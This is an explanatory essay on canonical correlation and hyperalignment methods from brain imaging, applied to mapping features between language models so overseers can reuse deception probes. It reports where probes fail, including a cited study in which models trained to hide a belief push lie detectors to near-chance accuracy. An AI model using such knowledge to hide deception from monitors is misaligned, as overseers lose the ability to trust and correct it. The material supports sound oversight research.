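# Class-based canonical correlation: can a method for aligning brains align the features of two AI models for oversight?

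## What does it mean to align two networks, and why would an overseer want it?

Class-based canonical correlation is a statistical method for matching two sets of measurements that share no coordinates. Neuroscientists use it to compare brains. They show several people pictures from the same categories, record each person's brain activity, and fit a mapping for each person that brings different people's responses to the same category close together. Artificial neural networks produce similar data. A network computes long lists of numbers between its input and its output, and two networks seldom arrange those numbers alike. A mapping between two AI models would let people use the tools they have for monitoring one model on the other.

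Aligning two networks here means finding that mapping. (Elsewhere in AI safety, an "aligned" model is one that pursues the goals its developers intended.) *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) sorts the research by three aims: measuring how similar two systems are, bringing two systems into a shared space, and retraining one system to resemble another. An overseer who wants to reuse a tool needs the shared space, and usually has to leave both models unchanged.

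### Activations, features and probes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the list it computes for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer. Most monitoring work on language models uses the residual stream, the running sum of earlier layers' outputs that the model passes from layer to layer. The model's width is the number of entries in the residual stream for one token. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, arrange the activations for N inputs as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, where each unit produces one number in the activation. An alignment method starts from two such matrices,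 one for each network.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text or the harmfulness of a request. Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in activation space, where an activation further along the direction means the input has more of the property. This is called the linear representation hypothesis, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness and political ideology among the concepts the hypothesis covers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates the hypothesis into several claims: a simple classifier can recover the concept from the activations, pushing the activations along the direction changes the output, and the whole activation is a sum of such directions.

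According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the evidence overwhelmingly favours linear directions, but models pack many features into overlapping subspaces. A direction estimated from a limited set of examples may therefore also pick up whatever else those examples had in common. A concept can also have more than one direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, projected it out, and searched again. They could repeat this about 20 times in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 times in larger ones, so the phrase "the deception direction" is a simplification.

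A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe computes the score w·x + b for an activation x, where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a constant offset. Only the part of x that lies along w affects the score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to a 2016 technique for diagnosing what information each layer of a network holds, which later researchers turned into active safety monitors.

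A steering direction is a vector that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) derives the vector from the contrast between the model's activations on prompts that show the behaviour and on prompts that show its opposite. A multiplier sets the strength, and its sign determines whether the model moves towards the behaviour or away from it.

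An overseer might have a probe that detects deceptive answers in model A and then need to monitor model B. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a common way to build such a probe. They write a plain factual statement as the model's response, once under an instruction to play an honest person and once under an instruction to play a deceptive one. They record the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and drop the last five tokens so that the probe cannot infer the instruction from whether the finished statement is true. Then they average the activations over the remaining tokens and fit a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model was given.

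Across ten test sets, the basic version of this probe had an average AUC of 0.689. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing.) It scored 0.984 on lies the model told under explicit instruction, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set where the prompt pressures the model to contradict facts it knows. Newer probes do better on some tasks. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), one type of probe on a very large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misbehaviour began than a separate language model acting as monitor. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to hide a belief, and on these models the median balanced accuracy of detectors that use activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is again guessing. At best, alignment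 gives the overseer of B a probe with the same faults it had on A.

### Why the probe cannot simply be copied

The most obvious obstacle is that models' residual streams can differ in width. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584 numbers in its residual stream, Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120. A probe with 3,584 weights can't score a list of 5,120 numbers. The models may also have different numbers of layers, so nobody can say in advance which layer of B corresponds to layer 20 of A.

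Equal widths would not help much, because the two networks' units have no common order. Suppose A and B each have two units. A's activation is (3, 1) for a deceptive answer and (1, 3) for an honest one, and the probe has weights (1, −1) and no offset, so it scores them +2 and −2. If B is the same network with its two units swapped, the copied probe scores the deceptive answer −2 and the honest one +2, so the overseer would flag the honest answers and pass the deceptive ones. If B's activations are instead A's rotated by a quarter turn, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3) and (1, 3) becomes (−3, 1). The copied probe then scores both answers −4 and cannot distinguish them, although B holds the same information as A. Weights of (1, 1) would restore the scores of +2 and −2.

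An overseer can't detect such a change from a network's behaviour, because the next layer can undo it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the algebra for a two-layer network, W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each unit separately. Replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹, where g is a permutation, leaves the output unchanged for every input. Without σ, the network is linear and g can be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches and skews the space.

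Real transformers, the networks behind language models, mix these cases. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, work out which part allows which change:

- The hidden units of a feed-forward layer can change places, but with the usual activation functions they cannot rotate into one another.
- Inside an attention head, any invertible change of coordinates cancels out.
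- The residual stream can rotate or reflect as a whole, because the only nonlinear step on its path rescales each activation by its length, and rotation leaves length alone.

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats the continuous symmetries as exact only in linear parts of the network, such as attention heads. It treats them as approximate in complete blocks because normalisation and bias terms restrict them.

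If B's activation y were always Mx, where x is A's activation for the same input and M is an invertible matrix, an overseer could transfer probes and steering directions from A to B exactly. Since w·x = w·(M⁻¹y), a probe with weights w on A becomes a probe with weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw and the same offset on B. A steering direction v becomes Mv. These two rules agree when M is a rotation but generally differ otherwise, so an overseer who transfers both a probe and a steering direction has to use the right rule for each. This assumes that M exists. The symmetry results concern networks that compute the same function, but two separately trained models compute different functions, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that even similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations. An overseer would have to test by experiment whether a linear map comes close enough.

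### The same problem between brains

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. When two people look at the same pictures, each person's responses form a matrix like the one for a network, with a row for each picture or moment and a column for each voxel. Matching the brains by anatomy roughly aligns the large regions, but the fine pattern inside a region still differs from person to person, so voxel 500 in one brain does not truly correspond to voxel 500 in the other.

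Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, align brains by their responses to stimuli instead of by location. They compute a matrix for each person that turns voxels into weighted sums, and choose the matrices so that different people's responses to the same stimulus are close together in a common space. In their account, people share the pattern of similarities and differences among responses, and the location of each response is incidental. They note that the procedure can also take data from artificial networks. Networks lack the rough anatomical match that brains start from, but researchers can run them on as many inputs as they like.

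Fitting such a matrix requires some decision about which responses belong together. An input is a single item that a person or model receives: one picture, one passage of text. A class label names a category that many inputs share. Yousefnezhad, Selvitella and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Hyperalignment for multi-subject fMRI data alignment*, illustrate the choice with two people who each see a house, a bottle, a second house and a second bottle. Paired alignment matches the responses to the same individual inputs, so the first person's response to the first house goes with the second person's response to that house. Class-based alignment brings all the house responses together, whichever house it was, and pushes them away from the bottles. (Canonical correlation analysis, which finds projections of two datasets that correlate as strongly as possible, can serve for either.)

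For the deception probe, paired alignment means running the same passages through A and B and fitting a map between the two activations for each passage. It needs no labels. Class-based alignment means collecting honest and deceptive answers from A, collecting others from B, and fitting a map that brings A's deceptive answers together with B's. Someone has to label the answers from both models, but the answers can differ. This helps because two models generating their own answers will rarely produce the same lie in the same words, and a model that only reads a passage the other wrote may not enter the state the overseer cares about.

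### Three uses for an overseer

In the running case, the overseer wants to align two networks in order to carry a monitor over to a new model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes how, without a map between the models, the overseer may have to collect labelled activations from the new one, choose a layer, and fit and validate another probe. This takes little compute, but good labels are hard to get, above all for deception. A false answer counts as a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of the existing models that researchers had trained to act deceptively. Researchers have already used linear maps to transfer probes and steering directions between some models, as in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model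 Stitching* (2025).

An overseer may also want to compare two versions of a model to learn what further training has changed inside it. The later version often keeps the earlier one's coordinate system. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared four base models with successors that developers had trained from them. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but a probe trained on the base model worked almost as well on the successor. This angle is meaningful only because the two models share a coordinate system. If the developer trains the next version from scratch, the overseer has to align the two models before measuring such an angle.

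The most ambitious use is to interpret an unfamiliar model through a well-studied one. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) start from Gemma 2 2B, for which other researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation using a few of many thousands of features, each with a short description. Puri and colleagues ran the same text through this model and several others, then fitted a map from the paired activations without labels for particular concepts. This let them search the unfamiliar models by topic. With a query built from features about secrets and deception, they found two related features in layer 12 of a Llama model. They estimate a saving of one to two orders of magnitude over interpreting each model from scratch.

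### Four tests of an alignment

At a minimum, an alignment should separate the labelled classes on new inputs. The overseer maps B's activations into A's coordinates, applies A's deception probe, and checks that new deceptive answers score above new honest ones. It matters how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs, because a probe that has already seen the vocabulary may mainly be recognising it. Tsatsos therefore held out whole types of prompt, each safe type together with the unsafe type that used the same alarming words.

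A crude map that sent every deceptive answer to one point and every honest answer to another would separate the classes perfectly but lose everything that distinguishes one lie from another. A harder test is whether the map matches individual inputs within a class. The researcher maps the activation for one text from A to B and finds its nearest neighbour among B's activations for many texts. The match is correct if that neighbour comes from the same text. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, ran this search on five models that they had joined through a shared space. On ordinary held-out text, the match was correct more than 99% of the time. On texts from nine behavioural categories, with 400 texts in each, it was correct between 61% and 79% of the time, which they attribute to the number of similar texts within each category. They had also screened out models that did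 not align in a preliminary search, where every candidate scored either above 90% or below 5%. The equivalent test in brains uses other people's responses to identify which short segment of a film a person was watching. Haxby and colleagues report an average accuracy of 1.0% after anatomical matching and 13.7% after hyperalignment, with chance below 0.1%.

The next test is whether the map works for a concept that played no part in the fit. An overseer who has fitted a map on honest and deceptive answers could use it to move a probe for harmful requests to model B. If the probe fails there, the map has captured little beyond the difference between honest and deceptive answers. In brain research, Haxby and colleagues found that mappings from experiments with a limited set of stimuli may suffice for those experiments but do not generalise well, while mappings from films carried over to unrelated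 experiments with still pictures. This gives some reason to expect trouble with a map fitted on only two classes of answer, which are much less varied than a film.

Finally, intervening on the matched direction should change behaviour as expected. The overseer maps a steering direction from A to B, adds it while B is answering, and checks whether B becomes more deceptive, or less when the sign is reversed, without unrelated changes in behaviour. Puri and colleagues did this with ordinary concepts, rescaling each activation to its original length after the addition, and the text shifted towards the concept. A probe can succeed by tracking something that merely accompanies deception, whereas intervention shows whether B's later layers use the direction at all. The other tests are still needed, because a map that carried only the deception direction might steer B well but fail to match individual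 inputs or transfer a second concept. An overseer could use such a map to move a single monitor, but not to read an unfamiliar model.

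## How does canonical correlation align recordings from different brains?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) takes two people's responses to the same stimuli and finds a weighted sum of each person's voxels so that the two sums rise and fall together. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace the idea to Jordan in 1875 and Hotelling in 1936. They compare CCA with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a single dataset varies most. CCA, by contrast, can pick out a signal that accounts for little of the variation in either dataset, if both datasets contain it.

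### Solving for two people

Let X₁ hold the first person's responses, with one row for each of N stimuli and one column for each voxel. X₂ holds the second person's responses to the same stimuli in the same order. The two matrices can have different numbers of columns. Subtract each column's mean, so that every column averages zero, and compute the covariance matrices C₁ = X₁ᵀX₁/N and C₂ = X₂ᵀX₂/N and the cross-covariance C₁₂ = X₁ᵀX₂/N. If a and b are lists of weights for the two people's voxels, the correlation between the weighted sums X₁a and X₂b is

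ρ = aᵀC₁₂b / √(aᵀC₁a · bᵀC₂b)

CCA chooses a and b to make ρ as large as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums with the highest correlation among those uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until there are as many pairs as the smaller dataset has dimensions.

Suppose we record two voxels in each of two people while they look at four pictures. The first person's voxels respond (4, −2, 2, −4) and (2, −4, 4, −2), and the second person's respond (4, −2, −4, 2) and (2, −4, −2, 4). Every correlation between a voxel in one brain and a voxel in the other is 0.1 or −0.1, so the voxels seem almost unrelated when compared one pair at a time. But the weights (1, −1), which subtract the second voxel from the first, give (2, 2, −2, −2) in both people, so ρ is 1.

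CCA finds these weights in four steps, which Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, give in nearly the same form:

1. Whiten each dataset. Multiplying X₁ by C₁^(−1/2) produces columns that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In the example, the first person's responses have variance 18 along the sum of the two voxels and 2 along their difference, so whitening shrinks the first by √18 and the second by √2.
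2. Compute the cross-covariance of the whitened data, T = C₁^(−1/2) C₁₂ C₂^(−1/2). After whitening, the denominator of ρ drops out, and the problem is to find two vectors u and v of length 1 that make uᵀTv as large as possible.
3. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) T = UΣVᵀ. This splits T into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. The stretches, called singular values, lie on the diagonal of Σ. The largest possible uᵀTv is the largest singular value, and the first columns of U and V reach it.
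4. Read off the results. The singular values are the canonical correlations, and the weights are the columns of P₁ = C₁^(−1/2)U and P₂ = C₂^(−1/2)V. In the example the correlations are 1 and 0.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin also interpret CCA geometrically. Each column of X₁ is a point in a space with one dimension per stimulus, and all the weighted sums of those columns form a subspace. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two people's subspaces. Mixing a person's voxels by any invertible matrix doesn't change the subspace, so it doesn't change the correlations either. This makes CCA attractive for neural networks, whose coordinates are largely arbitrary. If model B's activations were an exact invertible transformation of model A's, every canonical correlation would be 1.

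To carry a response x from the first brain to the second, a researcher computes its projections xP₁ and looks for the response in the second brain that has the same projections under P₂. This makes sense only for the pairs with high correlations. In the example, it would carry over only the difference between the voxels.

### One constraint for many people

With more than two people, researchers usually map everyone to a template, a common set of responses with one row per stimulus. Lorbert and Ramadge, in *Kernel Hyperalignment*, write this as a single problem:

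minimise Σᵢ ‖XᵢRᵢ − G‖², subject to RᵢᵀAᵢRᵢ = I

Rᵢ is person i's map into the common space, the template G is the average of everyone's mapped responses XᵢRᵢ, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Without a constraint, setting every Rᵢ to zero would give a perfect but useless match. Different choices of the matrix Aᵢ give different methods.

If Aᵢ is the identity matrix, Rᵢ can only rotate or reflect a person's responses, and finding the best Rᵢ is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Rotating or reflecting the responses preserves the distance between any two of them, so the pattern of similarities within each brain stays the same. If Aᵢ is XᵢᵀXᵢ, which is N times the person's covariance matrix, the mapped responses must have uncorrelated columns of equal variance. This is a form of multi-set CCA. With two people, minimising the distance between their mapped responses under this constraint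 is the same as maximising the sum of the canonical correlations. For more people, *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications* (Zhuang, Yang and Cordes, 2020) lists five objectives, such as the sum of all pairwise correlations or the sum of their squares.

One algorithm solves both versions. It multiplies each person's data by Aᵢ^(−1/2), averages the results into a first template, and goes through the people in turn. For each person, it takes the SVD of Aᵢ^(−1/2)XᵢᵀG, discards the singular values, and uses UVᵀ as that person's new rotation. It updates the template and repeats until the results barely change. When Aᵢ is the identity, multiplying by Aᵢ^(−1/2) does nothing, so multi-set CCA is Procrustes on whitened data.

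In the four-picture example, a Procrustes rotation leaves the shared signal with a variance of 2 and the private variation with a variance of 18, so any later comparison of distances will mostly reflect the private variation. CCA rescales both to a variance of 1. This gives a weak shared signal equal weight, but it also amplifies every weak direction that contains only noise.

### Hyperalignment and its successors

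Hyperalignment began with the rotation-only version. In *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) scanned 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and used the responses of 1,000 voxels in ventral temporal cortex, a region that responds to faces and objects. They rotated the second person's responses onto the first's, the third's onto the average of those two, and so on. They then rotated everyone's responses onto the resulting average, recalculated the average, and fitted each person's final rotation to the new one.

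They tested the rotations by fitting them on one half of the film, then using other people's responses to identify which 18-second segment of the other half a person was watching, out of more than 1,000 candidates. They picked the right segment 70.6% of the time, compared with 32.0% after anatomical matching alone. With rotations fitted on the whole film, a classifier trained on other people's responses to still pictures correctly identified which of seven kinds of face or object a person was seeing 63.9% of the time, about as often as one trained on the person's own data (63.2%).

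A map fitted on the film also worked for pictures of things the film had not shown. Haxby and colleagues removed every moment that showed a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the 30 seconds after it, and refitted the map. The classifiers recognised pictures of these animals as well as before. But maps fitted on a limited set of stimuli generalised poorly in this study. One fitted on the seven kinds of still picture identified film segments with 17.6% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for the map fitted on the film.

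*Regularized hyperalignment of multi-set fMRI data* (Xu, Lorbert and colleagues, 2012) treated Procrustes and CCA as two extremes and found that a compromise between them classified better. Lorbert and Ramadge write the compromise as Aᵢ = αI + βXᵢᵀXᵢ, where α = 1 and β = 0 give Procrustes, and moving weight from α to β approaches CCA. But when they tested the whole range on film data from ten people, pure Procrustes had the best or nearly the best accuracy.

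Their own contribution, the kernel version, addressed the size of the rotation matrices, which take up more than 18 gigabytes per person with 50,000 voxels. It works with similarities between time points, so the computation it needs depends on the number of time points and people. It can also align nonlinear features, such as products of pairs of voxels, but these made little difference. Accuracy on the seven kinds of picture in ventral temporal cortex was 35.7% after anatomical matching, 48.6% with ordinary linear hyperalignment and 50.4% with products of voxels. Across the entire cortex, hyperalignment barely improved on anatomical matching.

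The shared response model reduces the number of dimensions. *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model* describes person i's data as Xᵢ = SWᵢᵀ + Eᵢ. S holds k shared features for each time point, where k is much smaller than the number of voxels. Wᵢ holds the pattern of voxels through which that person expresses each feature, and its columns have length 1 and are at right angles. Eᵢ is what the model leaves unexplained. The fit alternates between averaging XᵢWᵢ over people to get S and taking an SVD of XᵢᵀS to get each Wᵢ.

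Measuring the model's error in each person's voxels matters because, with fewer features than voxels, a fit that only brings the projections XᵢWᵢ together can succeed by choosing directions in which nobody responds much. When Chen and colleagues tried such a fit, test accuracy fell as the fit improved. Their model matched film segments more accurately than hyperalignment did, and it can separate shared from private responses. In one experiment, 40 people heard an ambiguous story after one of two introductions that favoured different interpretations. A classifier identified from brain data which introduction a person had heard with 72% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 82% after the researchers removed the response common to everyone and kept only what was common within each group. Researchers have since applied the model to artificial networks.

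None of these methods gives the common space fixed axes. In the shared response model, rotating the shared features and everyone's maps together leaves the fit unchanged, so two templates fitted separately need to be aligned with each other. Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022) point out in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* that the original hyperalignment procedure can take m people in m! orders, each giving a different common space. An overseer therefore shouldn't interpret a single axis of the template without further work.

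### Why the rows must match

All these methods look for a correspondence between columns and assume that the rows already correspond. Row t must be everyone's response to the same stimulus, so experimenters play the same film to everyone in sync. If the rows do not match, the method does not detect the error. Suppose the second person in the four-picture example saw the second and third pictures in the opposite order and nobody corrected for it. The difference between that person's voxels becomes (2, −2, 2, −2). The sum of the first person's voxels is (6, −6, 6, −6), so CCA again finds a correlation of 1, but it has now matched the second person's shared signal to the first person's private variation. Because they need matched rows, all these methods are forms of paired alignment. Class-based versions relax this requirement.

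### Perfect correlations in noise

The example is also misleading because CCA would find a correlation of 1 whatever the second person's responses were. If they were instead the arbitrary numbers (3, 1, −5, 1) and (−3, 1, −5, 7), the first minus the second would be (6, 0, 0, −6), which is also twice the first person's first voxel minus that person's second voxel.

This has to happen because, after centring, the four numbers in each column add up to zero, so the columns lie in a three-dimensional space. Each person's two voxels span a plane through the origin of that space. Two such planes always share a line, which CCA finds. In general, as Song and colleagues note, if the two datasets have p and q features and p + q exceeds the number of samples N, at least p + q − N of the correlations are exactly 1 and carry no information about the true correlations. An overseer who ran 5,000 passages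 through two models of widths 3,584 and 4,096 would find at least 2,680 perfect correlations, even if the models had nothing in common. If either dataset alone has more features than samples, its covariance matrix has no inverse and the whitening step fails. Brain scans are usually in this position because they yield fewer time points than voxels, as Turek, Willke and colleagues note in *A Semi-Supervised Method for Multi-Subject fMRI Functional Alignment*.

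Estimated correlations can still be too high when N exceeds p + q. Song and colleagues simulated two datasets of 20 features each, with three true correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Even with 200 samples, the other 17 estimates were so far above zero that nobody could tell by eye how many correlations were real. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, proved that the estimated weights also do not converge to the true ones when the numbers of samples and features grow in proportion. The estimated projections lie on a cone around the true ones, and the cone narrows only as the number of samples per feature rises. Errors in the weights are more serious for alignment than errors in the correlations, because the weights define the map between the recordings.

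*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* shows how large the error can be in practice. The study used CCA to relate patients' brain connectivity to their symptoms, following an earlier study that had about 1.3 patients per variable. The first two correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, but they fell to roughly zero in test data.

### Remedies

A common remedy is to run PCA on each dataset first and give CCA only the leading components. If the two sets of components together number no more than the samples, CCA no longer produces perfect correlations automatically, but the results still depend on how many components are kept. Song and colleagues simulated 30 samples of two datasets with 20 features each. Each dataset had three shared signals and two stronger private ones. Keeping five components gave the best estimates. Keeping more made all the correlations too high, and keeping fewer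 made the real ones too low. PCA can also discard a shared signal, because it ranks directions by variance and a shared signal may have very little. In the four-picture example, the leading component of each person's data is pure private variation, so an analyst who kept only that component would find a correlation of zero.

Ridge regularisation keeps every direction but limits how much whitening can magnify the weak ones. It replaces C₁ with C₁ + λI, which adds λ to the variance in every direction. With λ = 2, the variances of 18 and 2 in the example become 20 and 4, and whitening magnifies the weak direction relative to the strong one by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3. As λ grows, whitening approaches a uniform rescaling and the solution approaches a Procrustes rotation. A rotation can't magnify noise, which may be why Procrustes did well for Lorbert and Ramadge, who had only 400 time points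 for nearly 3,000 voxels in each hemisphere. But 400 time points span at most 400 dimensions, and the data don't determine where the rotation should send a response outside them.

With either remedy, the researcher still needs to test the map on data that were not used to fit it. This means fixing the weights, applying them to new rows and computing the correlations again. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* did this with samples of increasing size from UK Biobank, a large British health study. As the sample grew, correlations fell in the training data and rose in the test data, where they reached 0.33 in the full cohort. The test correlations were indistinguishable from zero until the sample included at least 213 people.

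A permutation test is also useful. The researcher shuffles the rows of one dataset, refits CCA, and repeats this many times to see how high the correlations go by chance. In the four-picture example, every shuffle gives a correlation of 1, so the original 1 is not evidence of a real relationship. Both tests have to include any earlier selection of features. Before running CCA, the depression researchers had picked 150 connectivity measures out of about 30,000 because those measures correlated with symptoms in the same patients, and this selection inflated the result.

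Testing on held-out stimuli also doesn't show whether the template suits a new person. In the 2011 film test, the classifier had to identify segments from a person whose recordings had helped form the common space. Chen and colleagues instead built the template without the test person, then fitted that person's map to it using one half of the film and tested the map on the other half. An overseer adding a new model to an existing common space would have to run the same kind of test.

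## How do class labels enter, and how much of the map do they fix?

When two people have not seen the same stimuli, a researcher can align their responses by class label instead, but labels carry much less information than matched stimuli. If the method matches responses only by label, L classes fix at most L − 1 directions of the map between the two brains, however many stimuli each class contains.

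In a small example, two people each see two houses and two bottles, and we record two voxels in each person. The second person's responses are the first person's, rotated by 90 degrees.

| Stimulus | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| House 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| House 2 | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Bottle 1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| Bottle 2 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

In the first person's brain, voxel 1 separates houses from bottles and voxel 2 separates the two items within each class. In the second person's brain, voxel 2 separates the classes and voxel 1 separates the items, with the opposite sign.

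Paired alignment starts from the cross-covariance X₁ᵀX₂, which has rows (0, 16) and (−4, 0). Dividing it by the number of stimuli would not change the solution. The 16 links the first person's voxel 1 to the second person's voxel 2, and the −4 links voxel 2 to voxel 1 with the sign reversed. Both singular values, 16 and 4, are positive, so the Procrustes solution is unique. It is the quarter turn with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and it sends the first person's response to house 1, (2, 1), to (−1, 2), as it should.

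### Averaging each class

The simplest way to use labels is to average each person's responses within each class and run CCA on the averages. Let Y₁ be a matrix with one row per class and one column per stimulus, containing a 1 where the stimulus belongs to the class and a 0 elsewhere. Y₁X₁ then holds the sum of the first person's responses to each class, and the averages are

M₁ = (Y₁Y₁ᵀ)⁻¹Y₁X₁

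The second person has a separate label matrix, Y₂, because the two people may have seen different stimuli, and different numbers of them. M₁ and M₂ both have L rows, so CCA can treat each class as one stimulus that both people saw.

In the example, the averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) for the first person and (0, 2) and (0, −2) for the second. CCA correctly matches the first person's voxel 1 to the second person's voxel 2 with a correlation of 1, but it would give a correlation of 1 for any data with two classes. After centring, a voxel's two averages are a number and its negative, so any two voxels correlate at 1 or −1. If we swapped the second person's labels, pairing houses with bottles, CCA would flip a sign and again give 1.

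The same thing happens with more classes. L centred averages lie in a space of L − 1 dimensions. If both people have at least L − 1 voxels, each person's averages will normally span that whole space. The two people's subspaces are then identical, and all L − 1 correlations are 1. A permutation test can't help, because every shuffle of the classes gives the same result.

### Averages that keep their time course

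Brain studies partly avoid this problem because a trial is usually a recording over many time points. Spalding's *Source code for ieeg.decoding.joint_pca.alignment_methods* implements class averaging for recordings from small electrodes on the surface of the brain. In a related study, *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding*, Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2025) aim to combine data from several patients so that a speech decoder needs less data from each one.

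For each class that both patients have, the code averages the trials at each time point, then stacks the averages into a matrix with one row per class and time point. With 10 classes and 50 time points, CCA gets 500 rows instead of 10. If each patient's data has 30 features, 10 rows would force the correlations to be 1, but 500 rows do not, so a high correlation is some evidence of a real match. Both patients' data must have the same number of features, and the documentation suggests using PCA for this. When labels are sequences of speech sounds, only identical sequences count as the same class. To map patient B's data into patient A's coordinates, the code multiplies the data by B's CCA weights and then by the pseudoinverse of A's weights.

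The time points also fix more of the map. Suppose the four rows of the example were class averages at two time points: houses early in the trial, houses late, bottles early and bottles late. Pairing rows by class and time point gives the same cross-covariance as before, with two singular values above zero, and recovers the quarter turn. Each combination of class and time point effectively acts as its own label. But the second direction now separates early from late, and carries no information about how one house differs from another.

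This only partly avoids the problem. Responses at neighbouring time points are similar, so 50 time points supply far fewer than 50 independent constraints. If activity rises in every class when the patient starts to speak, that rise alone could produce a high correlation, even though it doesn't distinguish the classes. Averaging also removes the differences between trials of the same class. Finally, the method needs a shared timeline. An experimenter can line up trials by the moment a picture appears or a word begins, but two language models that answer in their own words share no such moment except the start of the answer.

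### Pairing individual responses by label

Spalding's code also offers a version without averaging. It shuffles the trials within each class and pairs them off, using as many trials as the smaller dataset has. The four individual pictures can be paired in four equally likely ways. The first row of the cross-covariance is always (0, 16). The second row is (−4, 0) if both classes are paired correctly, (4, 0) if both are paired incorrectly, and (0, 0) if only one is paired correctly. Its average over the four pairings is zero. A single shuffle can therefore appear to fix a second direction, whose sign is random.

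Local Discriminant Hyperalignment avoids the luck by using every possible pair. Yousefnezhad and Zhang (2016), in *Local Discriminant Hyperalignment for multi-subject fMRI data alignment*, object that ordinary hyperalignment compares only responses at the same position in the time series. Their method also rewards correlation between other pairs from the same category and penalises correlation between categories. Write xᵢ for the first person's response at time point i and yⱼ for the second person's response at time point j, both as columns. Let αᵢⱼ be 1 if the two time points have the same label and 0 if they don't. The method computes a same-class term and a different-class term,

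S = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ xᵢyⱼᵀ  and  D = Σᵢⱼ (1 − αᵢⱼ) xᵢyⱼᵀ

and uses S − (η/T²)D where CCA would use the cross-covariance. T is the number of time points and η is the number of pairs with the same label, so η/T² is the share of all pairs that belong together. The rest is ordinary CCA, with each person's full covariance matrix for the whitening. With several people, the algorithm repeats this until the maps stop changing and averages everyone's mapped responses into a template. It then fits new people to the template by ordinary hyperalignment, without labels.

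### Why L classes fix at most L − 1 directions

The same-class term has a simpler form. Let sₖ be the sum of the first person's responses to class k, and tₖ the sum of the second person's. Multiplying out sₖtₖᵀ gives one product for every pair of responses in the class, so

S = Σₖ sₖtₖᵀ

By the same reasoning, D is the sum of sₖtₗᵀ over all pairs of different classes k and l. Adding the two terms gives every class paired with every class:

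S + D = (Σₖ sₖ)(Σₗ tₗ)ᵀ

If the data are centred and every time point has a label, each person's class sums add up to zero. The right-hand side is then zero, so D = −S, and the expression the method puts into CCA becomes (1 + η/T²)S. The penalty on different classes therefore multiplies every entry of S by the same number and leaves the map's directions unchanged. In the example, 8 of the 16 pairs share a label, so the penalty multiplies S by 1.5.

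The limit on the number of directions follows from the same fact. Because the class sums add up to zero, the last one, s_L, is minus the sum of the others. Substituting this into S gives

S = Σₖ sₖ(tₖ − t_L)ᵀ, with k running from 1 to L − 1

Each term in this sum is a column times a row, so it has only one singular value above zero. A sum of L − 1 such terms has at most L − 1 singular values above zero. Every other direction has a singular value of zero, so the labels don't determine which direction it should be matched with.

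Research on discriminative CCA, which combines two sets of measurements of the same labelled objects, contains the same result. Guo and Wu (2019), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis (CCA) Based Multi-View Classification*, note that the weight on the between-class penalty has no effect, because the within-class and between-class terms are exact negatives of each other. Shin and Park (2011), in *Analysis of correlation based dimension reduction methods*, write the within-class term as a product of class sums and conclude that its rank is generally one less than the number of classes. Adding people doesn't raise this limit, because each new person's data is still used only as L class sums. Gao, Qi and colleagues (2021) extend discriminative CCA to more than two datasets and show that one can predict the best number of dimensions quite accurately in advance.

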